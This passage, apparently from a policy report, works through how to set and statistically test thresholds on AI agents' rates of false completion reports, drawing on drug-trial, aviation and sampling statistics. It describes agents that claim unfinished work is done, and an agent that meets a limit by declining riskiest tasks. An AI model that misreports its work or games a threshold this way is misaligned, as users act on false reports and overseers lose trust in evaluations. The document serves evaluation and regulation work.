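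Sometimes the scenario is flawed. DeceptionBench, a test with 150 scenarios, reported 97.1% agreement between its grader and people. When Gupta and colleagues read the scenarios, they found that 27 (18%) had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a wealthy client asks a junior associate to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The fact that the client never made the donation is in the grader's notes but not in the prompt. A model that helped would count as deceptive for relying on the only information it had.

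### Message, task or hour

The rate also depends on what the tester divides by. If an agent sends 20 progress messages per task, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a false claim, about 1 task in 50 will contain one. A company could truthfully publish the lower, per-message rate, and could even reduce it by making the agent send more messages.

Counting failures per hour has a different problem, which is that it makes slower agents look safer. If two agents each make a false report in 1 task in 1,000, but one takes ten minutes per task and the other takes two hours, the faster agent averages six false reports per 1,000 hours of work and the slower one averages 0.5. The slower agent looks twelve times safer, although users get the same number of false reports for the same amount of finished work.

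The best denominator is the unit people rely on. For false completion, that is the task, because the user reads one final report and acts on it. Hours make more sense for failures that can happen at any time while an agent has access to a system, such as using a password without permission. Drug safety researchers similarly count side effects per patient-year when patients take a medicine for different lengths of time.

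An agent can only make a false completion claim about work it has not finished, so these claims can be counted per task or per unfinished task. Suppose an agent leaves 10% of tasks unfinished and misreports 5% of those. Users receive a false report in 0.5% of tasks. A more capable successor leaves only 2% unfinished but misreports 20% of them, which lowers the rate per task to 0.4%. Users receive slightly fewer false reports, but the new agent is four times as likely to misreport a task it has not finished. The threshold should apply to the rate per task, because that measures the risk to users. The rate per unfinished task should be reported beside it, because it measures the model's propensity to misreport and so shows what would happen if users began setting harder work.

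### Severity classes

In a false completion, an agent may claim to have added a comment to a file or to have made a backup when it has not. If both count equally, an agent with nine trivial failures and one serious one in 10,000 tasks has the same failure rate as an agent with one trivial failure and nine serious ones. Cancer trials avoid this by grading side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death) and reporting the grades separately.

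Pooling different behaviours hides just as much. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the eight general questions. They measured how much each behaviour had worsened, with 1 as the worst possible result. In 68% of pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

A pooled rate may also fall mostly because the least serious failures become rarer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models they had deliberately trained to misbehave and trained them further to give consistent answers. A grader scored each response from 0 to 100, with low scores for the worst. The further training reduced misaligned responses by 1.6 percentage points on average when they counted only scores below 20, and by 6.7 points when they counted all scores below 40. Most of the improvement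 was therefore in borderline responses, those scoring between 20 and 40.

A threshold rule could define three classes of false completion, each with its own limit: those that a user would notice and fix in minutes, those that waste hours of work, and those that hide an irreversible loss. The designer of a scenario can assign the class in advance, based on what is at stake in the task, so that graders don't have to judge severity as well as truth. More classes make the test more expensive, because serious failures are rarer and take more runs to find. Each additional limit also increases the chance that a good model fails by bad luck. Three or four classes are probably enough.

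### The model or the whole system

The treatment in a drug trial includes the dose. The equivalent for an agent is its scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software that a company adds to a model. Vishwarupe and colleagues show why this matters with two hypothetical medical services that no test of the model alone can distinguish, because both are built on the same one. The first service passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

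They then tested the effect of scaffolding on three real models, using four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. Graders who did not know which instructions were in use scored from 0 to 2 how well each response helped the user check it. Instructions designed to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with the plain chatbot instructions.

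The experiment was small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination, and it measured a helpful behaviour rather than misbehaviour. Still, scaffolding evidently changes some models more than others, so a tester cannot measure the bare model and apply a standard adjustment. Scaffolding can also change misbehaviour itself. In OpenAI's office-work tests, a written policy on approvals more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes.

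These results support deVadoss's proposal to tie a pass to one fixed system. This is straightforward when one company builds and runs the whole agent, but awkward when a developer sells access to a model that thousands of other companies wrap in their own software, because the developer can't test every combination. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the model alone are cheaper and easier to compare, and propose a fixed set of standard scaffolds as a compromise. A regulator could require the model to stay under the threshold on all of them, and require a new test from any customer who gives the agent riskier tools than the standard scaffolds include. Some combinations would remain untested, but it would be clear which ones.

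### Correcting for grader error

Even with a good definition, a grader will raise some false alarms and miss some failures, but a tester who knows two numbers about the grader can correct for both. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true misbehaviour rate and q is the share of runs that the grader flags, then

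q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the real failures that the grader caught and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the example threshold, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, which would both be good for a language model. In 100,000 runs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 false completions and about 500 of the 99,900 honest runs. It therefore flags about 590 runs, or 0.59%, and roughly 85% of the flagged runs are honest.

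Without the correction, the agent would appear to fail almost six times as often as it does. Even an agent that never made a false report would show a rate of 0.5%, five times the threshold, so no agent could realistically pass. The correction divides 0.0059 + 0.995 − 1, or about 0.0009, by 0.895, which gives the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction works only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. If the true specificity is 99.5% but the tester believes it is 99.6%, the estimate doubles to about 0.2%. If the tester believes it is 99.4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. To measure the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 76,000 runs already known to be honest.

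It usually takes less work to have people review every flagged run. In the example, they would read 590 runs instead of 100,000, which takes about 49 hours at five minutes each. If they judge correctly, they confirm the 90 real failures and discard the 500 false alarms. The tester still has to allow for failures the grader missed. Reading unflagged runs at random finds these slowly, since only about 1 in 10,000 contains one. A better method is to plant known false completions among the runs and count how many the grader catches.

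That last step matters because a company that chooses its own grader gains from a lax one. A grader that catches half the failures halves the measured rate, and reviewing the responses it flags will not reveal the failures it missed. A grader's sensitivity may also vary between the models being tested. Domingues and colleagues checked candidate graders on responses from outside the model family that had produced most of their labelled examples. Every grader agreed less with the human labels on these responses, and two agreed much less. The planted failures should therefore come from the same model as the runs.

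### Moving the cutoff

Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no, and the tester chooses a cutoff beyond which a run counts as a failure. A stricter cutoff catches more real failures (higher sensitivity) but also raises more false alarms (lower specificity). Several papers from 2026 re-scored the same responses to measure how much the choice of cutoff matters.

Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, then asked it general questions. Two graders scored its answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and scores below 30 counted as failures. The misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on whether a score of exactly 30 also counted as a failure. Under a 10% limit, the model would have passed or failed depending on these two choices, which most reports never mention.

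Whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts as a failure could greatly change the measured rate. For a model trained on a set of legal examples, the rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 was acceptable and 42.0% if it was not. This seems to be because graders tend to give round numbers. In Africa and Mani's results, moving the cutoff from 25 to 30 or from 35 to 40 changed nothing, as one would expect if almost every score were a multiple of ten.

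A language model used as a grader computes a probability for every possible score, and averaging over these probabilities gives a finer result. With this method, Gupta and colleagues got 32.7% for the legal model wherever they put the boundary. However, the makers of the newest models often restrict access to the probabilities. Domingues and colleagues had to rule out GPT-6 Astra as a grader for this reason and used two much older models.

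Changing the cutoff affected comparisons between models far less than it affected the rates. Domingues and colleagues ranked eight models under 15 combinations of cutoffs, and only neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Africa and Mani's training reduced misalignment in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cutoff they tried. When Bakman and colleagues moved their cutoff between 50 and 90, the absolute rates changed but still rose after training.

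These results are reassuring for researchers, who mostly want to know whether one model is worse than another. They are less reassuring for a regulator, because a threshold applies to the absolute score, which is the quantity that changed. Gupta and colleagues advise treating such scores as relative measures, not absolute guarantees of safety. A rule requiring a new model to do no worse than its predecessor, with the same grader scoring both, would follow that advice. A rule with an absolute limit has to specify the grader's exact version, its instructions, the cutoff and the treatment of boundary scores, and the company has to repeat the calibration whenever any of them changes.

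This problem affects false completion less than it affects a general alignment score. A program can often check whether the work is finished, for instance by running tests that the agent never saw, so the grader only has to decide what the report claimed. The wording of the definition then sets the cutoff, and its examples of borderline claims take the place of the number 30 used in the other tests.

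## Choosing the number

xAI gave no reason for setting its limit on dishonesty at one half. A regulator who has defined false completion carefully still has to defend 1 in 1,000 against critics who want 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. One way is to start from the total harm that society will tolerate. The regulator could also borrow a figure from another industry, or compare the model with whatever people would otherwise use.

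### A risk budget

A risk budget works backwards from harm. The regulator decides how many harmful events a year are tolerable, then divides by the number of uses and by the chance that a failure does harm:

threshold = tolerable harms per year / (uses per year × chance that a failure causes harm)

The company in the earlier example handles 10 million tasks a day. Suppose that 1 false report in 100 leads to a serious loss, such as a customer releasing broken software, and that the regulator will tolerate one such loss a day. The company can then make at most 100 false reports a day, so the threshold is 100 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 100 serious losses a day.

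The same budget gives very different thresholds to companies of different sizes.

| Tasks per day | Threshold that allows one serious loss a day |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The main objection to a budget for each company is that a customer of the smallest company in the table could receive false reports 10,000 times as often as a customer of the largest. A large company could also divide its product among ten subsidiaries and claim ten budgets. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, points out that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion looks at one company at a time.

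Whether the budget should grow with use depends on the harm. An agent that does ten times as many tasks brings roughly ten times the benefit, so it seems fair to tolerate ten times as many ordinary losses. The threshold per task then stays the same. A fixed total makes more sense for harms that no amount of useful work could offset, such as an attack on a power grid. For false completion, a budget per million tasks is probably better.

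The least certain input is the chance that a failure causes harm. If it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the threshold has to be ten times stricter. Few false reports do damage while users check every one, but the chance of harm rises as users come to trust an agent and check less. A better agent may therefore need a stricter threshold than the agent it replaced. A regulator could estimate the chance of harm by following up a sample of known false reports to see what the users lost.

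A budget can also cover several kinds of task. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem multiply the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs, and add the results. For example, an agent might make false reports in 0.05% of short tasks and 0.5% of long ones. If 10% of its tasks are long, the overall rate is 0.095%, just under 1 in 1,000. If the share of long tasks doubles to 20%, the rate rises to 0.14%, although the agent has not changed.

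Budgets work best for harms that are frequent enough to count. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where modelling is possible, but say that the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary widely. A budget for that risk could set a very precise threshold based on a guess.

### One in a billion

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Regulators derived this figure from an accident budget. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours and divided that allowance equally among the hundred or so ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically.

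The main objection to borrowing the figure is that it was calculated for crashes. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, one failure in a billion hours is one in six billion tasks. The company with 10 million tasks a day would be allowed one false report every 600 days. That is far too strict for a mistake that usually wastes a few minutes of a developer's time.

Aircraft makers support the figure by tracing and inspecting the software and duplicating critical parts, rather than by flying for billions of hours. If three independent computers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion. But three copies of a language model are not independent, because a task that misleads one will often mislead the others. Inspection doesn't help much either, since nobody can read a neural network's behaviour from its weights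 the way an engineer can read a program's behaviour from its code.

Levy and Perl propose to keep aviation's public limit and replace inspection with a statistical test. An authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. Levy and Perl argue that these values express how much risk society accepts, so engineering cannot supply them. The developer then tests the system, which passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate (the highest true rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence) is no higher than the limit. Because the authority sets the limit, a company cannot choose one that its model has already met. An outsider can also show that a certificate is wrong by repeating the test.

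The second stage uses a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which works as follows for an image classifier:

1. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of an image.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the network gives to its favourite wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transforms them if they don't.
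4. The tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.

The curve can be used to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin for error.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is harder to apply to language models. When testers change random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution even after transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of an exact count, but an error that large would exceed a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which is 0.1 percentage points. The fallback is to count every possible case, which is impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

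The margin for error is another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Levy and Perl call the inequality notoriously conservative. Using it to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence would require about 2.3 million sampled inputs even if none failed, compared with about 4,600 for a method designed for counting rare failures.

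A deeper problem is that RoMA would miss an agent that falsely reports success however the user words the request, because it measures whether small changes to an input alter the answer, and this agent's answer stays the same. The units can also mislead. Levy and Perl's worked example, a hypothetical emergency brake for cars, starts from a limit of one failure in a billion hours but then applies the same figure to the chance of an error on an altered image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the two limits differ by a factor of about 100,000.

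A regulator could adopt the first stage without the second. An authority would fix the number publicly, and testers would count failures directly.

### Comparison with people or the previous model

The regulator can avoid setting an absolute number by requiring the agent to make false reports no more often than the people who did the work before it, or than the model it replaces.

It is fair to compare an agent's misbehaviour rate with that of the people whose work it takes over, but someone has to measure the human rate on the same tasks, using the same definition of misbehaviour. Even if the rates are equal, the harm may not be, because different people tend to make different mistakes, whereas one flaw in a model can give thousands of customers the same false report on the same day.

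An easier option is to run the previous model through the same test and use its rate as the limit. The main objection is that the previous model may have misbehaved too often. If it misreported 5% of tasks, a rule that only forbids a higher rate would permit 5% indefinitely.

No finite test can prove that two products are exactly equally safe, so regulators need to allow some difference, called the non-inferiority margin. A product passes if the upper bound on the difference is within the margin. Companies benefit from a wide margin. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*, a review of advice from European regulators in 2008 and 2009, found that the regulators recommended a stricter margin in 40% of their responses on the subject.

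### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA used such margins for drugs against type 2 diabetes, which it approves for lowering blood sugar. By 2008, several studies had suggested that some of these drugs, or very intensive treatment, might harm the heart. FDA (2018) later summarised them for its advisers:

- In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients (1.47%) died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 (0.67%) on a placebo or another drug.
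- An analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone to 43% more heart attacks. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of that class of drugs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98% more.
- In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under intensive treatment to lower blood sugar, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

In July 2008, most members of an advisory committee thought that an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 times the comparator's risk was reasonable. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits instead. Before approval, a company should show that the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of cardiovascular risks was below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The guidance was formally a recommendation, but FDA applied it to every new diabetes drug.

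The looser first limit allowed a much smaller trial before approval. Suppose that the new drug is exactly as safe as the comparator, and that the trial has two groups of equal size. For a 90% chance of passing, the number of events (deaths, heart attacks and strokes) that the trial needs is about

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of passing. A margin of 1.8 requires about 122 events, so SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of semaglutide, was designed to record at least 122. A margin of 1.3 requires about 610.

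The formula also works for two language models that each fail about once in 1,000 tasks. Testers would need about 122,000 runs in total for a margin of 1.8, 610,000 for a margin of 1.3, and 4.6 million for a margin of 1.1.

The agency warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The lower bound would then be above 1.25, so the trial would pass the numerical test despite strong evidence of harm. A rule for AI models should likewise limit both the best estimate and the upper bound.

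By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some showed a reduction. The FDA approved some of the drugs, including Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing cardiovascular deaths, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. The trials also gave the agency far stronger evidence. For saxagliptin, it had 1,222 cardiovascular events from the new trial, compared with 40 from the original ones. The new trial also found more hospital admissions for heart failure, an outcome outside the main endpoint.

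The results raised the question of whether every new drug still needed such a trial. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), the committee voted 10 to 9 that the agency should still require every new drug to rule out an unacceptable risk. But most members wanted to replace the two limits, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

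The agency went further and withdrew the guidance. The draft that replaced it, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no general limit on the risk ratio. Under the draft, companies should supply at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the drug, including data from 1,500 patients who took it for at least a year and 500 who took it for at least two. The data should also cover minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. The agency explained that the trials had found no increase in the main risk, and that its advisers wanted further studies to depend on whether a drug showed warning signs.

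*Translating recent results from the Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials into clinical practice* describes a later trial in US veterans, in which patients taking rosiglitazone had no higher risk of heart attack. This made the earlier warning about the drug less clear, so the rule may have been stricter than necessary, though it may also have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs.

The FDA could relax its rule after eight trials produced the same reassuring result. AI models have no such record, and xAI's results on MASK rose and fell sharply from one model to the next. For now, there is a good case for testing every new model, and a regulator could relax the requirement later if results became similarly consistent.

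### How small allowances add up

The EU Code of Practice also uses comparison, though without a numerical margin. In Appendix 2, Samwald and colleagues allow a provider to class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk.

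A provider that qualifies can skip the outside evaluation and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, is exempt from publishing summaries. However, the Code does not define "negligible" as a number. The choice of number could matter a lot, since of the FDA's two limits, a margin of 1.8 needs only a fifth of the evidence that a margin of 1.3 does.

Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip gradually, because each product may be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. Statisticians call this biocreep in drug trials. Suppose every new model misbehaves 10% more often than its predecessor, and the regulator tests each one with a margin of 1.3 and a sample that produces 610 failures. Each model would have a slightly better than even chance of passing. After ten generations, the misbehaviour rate would be 2.6 times the original, so a rate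 of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 385. If each model were 30% worse and somehow passed, the final rate would be almost 14 times the original.

Ten generations may not take long, because AI companies often release several models a year. The simplest protection is to compare each new model with the same reference model, so that small increases cannot accumulate unnoticed. The company would have to keep that model runnable, because testers must rerun it whenever the scenarios or the grader change. An absolute ceiling, such as 1 in 1,000, would also protect users if the reference model itself misbehaved too often.

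### Who should decide

All these methods involve a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should make that judgement. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
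|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The EU Code and California's SB 53 largely leave the choice to companies, the option the experts liked least. The experts' major concerns included conflicts of interest (1.54) and the possibility that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

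The experts supported limits based on capabilities (1.13), on the probability and severity of harm (1.07), and on capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.01). Their support for limits on the computing power used in training was weak (0.28). Only one of the 98 statements mentioned propensities, so the survey provides little direct evidence about limits on misbehaviour rates.

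The experts gave almost equal support to three ways of justifying a number: expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). However, they worried that other industries' thresholds might not suit AI (0.82). They were neutral (0.00) on a statement that breaching a risk threshold should not automatically block deployment because estimates of risk are too unreliable. That argument is weaker for a misbehaviour rate than for the probability of a catastrophe, because testers can count instances of misbehaviour.

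These results are only a rough guide. In autumn 2024, fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

### The cost of strictness

A stricter threshold can do more harm than good. Suppose a company reduces its rate of false reports from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000 by making the agent decline the riskiest 5% of tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, users receive 5,000 fewer false reports. This saves about 1,060 hours if each correction takes 12.71 minutes, the average from the sessions that Yang and colleagues traced. But people now have to do 500,000 tasks themselves, which takes about 83,000 hours at ten minutes each. The change is worthwhile only if the average false report does as much harm as losing more than about 17 hours of work. A missing database column probably does less harm than that, but losing a company's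 only backup could easily do more.

EU law requires regulators to consider such burdens. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that an EU measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, and balanced. It is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work as well, and balanced only if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. A limit of one in a billion on false completion would probably not be balanced. Even a moderate limit might be unnecessary if an automatic check of every report protected users equally well with less burden.

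One compromise is to set two numbers. The company may not deploy the model if its rate is above the higher number, and need not do anything more if the rate is below the lower one. If the rate is between them, the company must keep reducing it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Safety engineers call this principle ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", and the experts in the Oxford survey supported it (0.90). For false completion, the two numbers might be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

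### A floor on usefulness

An agent could meet any limit on false completion by refusing every task. The FDA avoided this problem in its rule for diabetes drugs. An inert pill would have had the same cardiovascular risk as a placebo, but the agency also required evidence that a drug lowered blood sugar.

A threshold on misbehaviour needs a similar companion, which could be a minimum share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. Consider two agents that each receive 10,000 tasks:

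| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 8,900 | 4,500 |
| Tasks declined or honestly reported as unfinished | 1,092 | 5,499 |
| False completions | 8 | 1 |
| Misbehaviour rate | 0.08% | 0.01% |

Both agents have rates under 1 in 1,000, and B looks eight times safer. But with a floor of 85%, A would pass and B would fail.

The regulator could base the floor on the previous model, for example by allowing the new model's completion rate to be at most two percentage points lower. It should set separate floors for easy and hard tasks, because a company could otherwise meet an overall floor by making the agent decline the hard ones. Requests that a model ought to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack, should not count towards the floor. Only tasks that pass an independent check should count as completed, so that an agent cannot reach the floor by claiming work it has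 not done.

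## How many test runs a threshold requires

An agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without a false report may still exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would make no false reports in 1,000 tasks 37% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary software, where a measured failure rate isn't enough to tell whether a program meets a limit without an estimate of how far the true rate could be from the measured one.

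If graders judge every run correctly and testers draw tasks at random from those users will set, the number of runs needed follows from basic probability.

### Tests with no failures

The simplest decision rule passes a model only if it never fails in the test. If the true misbehaviour rate is p, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability

(1 − p)^n

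A regulator who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a model at the threshold would produce a clean test at most 5% of the time. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) = 2,994.2

so the model needs 2,995 clean runs. A model above the threshold would be even less likely to produce them.

The same formula gives the upper bound after any clean test. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the upper bound after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and showing that it is probably below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs.

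This rule protects users well, but it also rejects many agents that meet the threshold. An agent at half the threshold, making a false report in 1 task in 2,000, would pass only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the threshold would pass 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000, so the standard in practice is far stricter than the published one.

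Demanding more certainty increases the number of clean runs required and makes a safer model less likely to pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a regulator who thinks a model's misbehaviour rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as delaying the better one, the regulator needs 9,204 runs without misbehaviour before approving release. The better model would have about a 1% chance of achieving this.

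### Tests that allow some failures

Factories have the same problem when they inspect a sample of parts from a large batch. Under the plans described in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, an inspector counts the defective parts and accepts the batch, rejects it or, in some plans, takes another sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the largest acceptable number of defects c. Each plan has a curve showing the chance of accepting a batch at each defect rate. Manufacturers customarily accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. A safety regulator would probably want the risk of passing an unsafe system to be the smaller of the two.

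For a language model, the chance of at most c failures in n independent runs is

P(at most c failures) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. For each value of c, the regulator finds the smallest n at which a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes no more than 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Agent at 1 in 1,000 passes | Agent at 1 in 2,000 passes | Agent at 1 in 10,000 passes |
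|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 5% | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 5% | 82% | over 99% |
| 17 | about 25,500 | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

With about 19,440 runs and 12 failures allowed, the false fail rate for an agent at half the threshold drops from 78% to about 18%. The extra runs benefit a company with a good agent, while an agent at the threshold is no more likely to pass than before. Twelve failures in 19,440 runs is a measured rate of 0.06%, so an agent still has to do clearly better in the test than the threshold requires.

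Fewer false fails also help a regulator, because they reduce the share of approved agents that are over the threshold. That share can be much higher than 5%, which is only the chance that an agent just over the threshold passes. Suppose companies submit 100 agents, 90 just over the threshold and 10 at half of it. The test that allows no failures would pass about 4.5 of the bad agents and 2.2 of the good ones, so two thirds of the approved agents would be over the threshold. Allowing 12 failures would pass the same number of bad agents but 8.2 good ones, which lowers that share to about 35%.

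For planning, Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that avoids searching for n. If p₀ is the threshold and p is the rate that the developer expects the model to have, then

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the acceptable risks of a false fail and a false pass. For a 10% false fail rate and a 5% false pass rate, a is 1.28 and b is 1.645. An agent at half the threshold then needs about 26,000 runs, close to the 25,500 in the table. The formula also shows why borderline models are so expensive to test. An agent at nine tenths of the threshold would need about 820,000 runs, because the gap between p₀ and p is squared.

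At ten minutes per task, 19,440 runs take 3,240 hours of agent time. Apollo had three days with Astra, so it would have needed to run 45 copies around the clock. That is feasible for a large developer, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take a hundred times as much agent time.

### The exact upper bound

A tester can also use a test result to calculate an upper bound on an agent's true failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson method sets this bound at the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur in only 5% of tests. Suppose an agent fails twice in 5,000 runs. Its measured rate is 0.04%, well under the limit of 0.1%. But the upper bound is 0.126%, because an agent with that true rate would fail two or fewer times in 5% of such tests. Since the bound is above the limit, the test has not yet shown that the agent meets it.

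*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether a company should accept a control system, such as one that adjusts a mobile phone network, from a supplier who won't reveal how it works. It certifies the system only if the upper bound is at or below the limit. It rejects the more familiar error margin based on the normal distribution because that margin is unreliable when failures are rare. After 100 runs without a failure, for example, the normal formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

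Astra's 34 serious flags in OpenAI's coding replay put the upper bound on its rate at 0.083%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 put the lower bound on its rate at 0.11%. If the tasks were independent, chance is unlikely to explain why Astra's measured rate fell below 1 in 1,000 and Sol's above it.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Many tests end without showing convincingly that a model's misbehaviour rate is above or below the threshold. The decision rule has to state what happens then. It can pass the model unless the test shows that its rate is above the threshold, or fail the model unless the test shows that its rate is below it.

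At 95% confidence, the two versions treat good and bad agents very differently.

| Runs | Rule | Agent at 1 in 500 passes | Agent at 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fail only if shown to be above | 98% | almost always |
| 100 | Pass only if shown to be below | never | never |
| 2,995 | Fail only if shown to be above | 61% | almost always |
| 2,995 | Pass only if shown to be below | 0.2% | 22% |
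| 19,440 | Fail only if shown to be above | 3% | almost always |
| 19,440 | Pass only if shown to be below | almost never | 82% |

If the regulator has to prove that an agent is over the limit, a company with a bad agent does best by running a small test. It could run 100 tasks, find nothing conclusive and release an agent that misbehaves at twice the permitted rate. If the company instead has to prove that its agent is under the limit, a small test won't help it, and a company with a good agent has a reason to run a large one.

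FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, since the trial may have been too small. Drug companies usually have to prove that a drug works, so a small, inconclusive trial does not help them. But such a trial can help a company when the test is for harm, because the company wants to find no effect.

US water regulators faced this problem when testing wastewater. A laboratory places small aquatic organisms in diluted wastewater and in clean water, then compares how well they survive, grow or reproduce. The traditional analysis assumes that the wastewater is not toxic unless the difference is statistically significant. A careless laboratory whose results vary widely is therefore less likely to find a violation.

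In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an optional alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity, which presumes that the wastewater is toxic. According to an EPA training course (EPA 2024), a discharger passes by showing that organisms in the wastewater did at least 75% as well as those in clean water on long-term effects such as growth, and at least 80% as well on short-term effects such as survival. Better data can only help a discharger whose wastewater is truly safe. EPA also advises naming the method of analysis in the permit, so that nobody can choose it after the test has begun.

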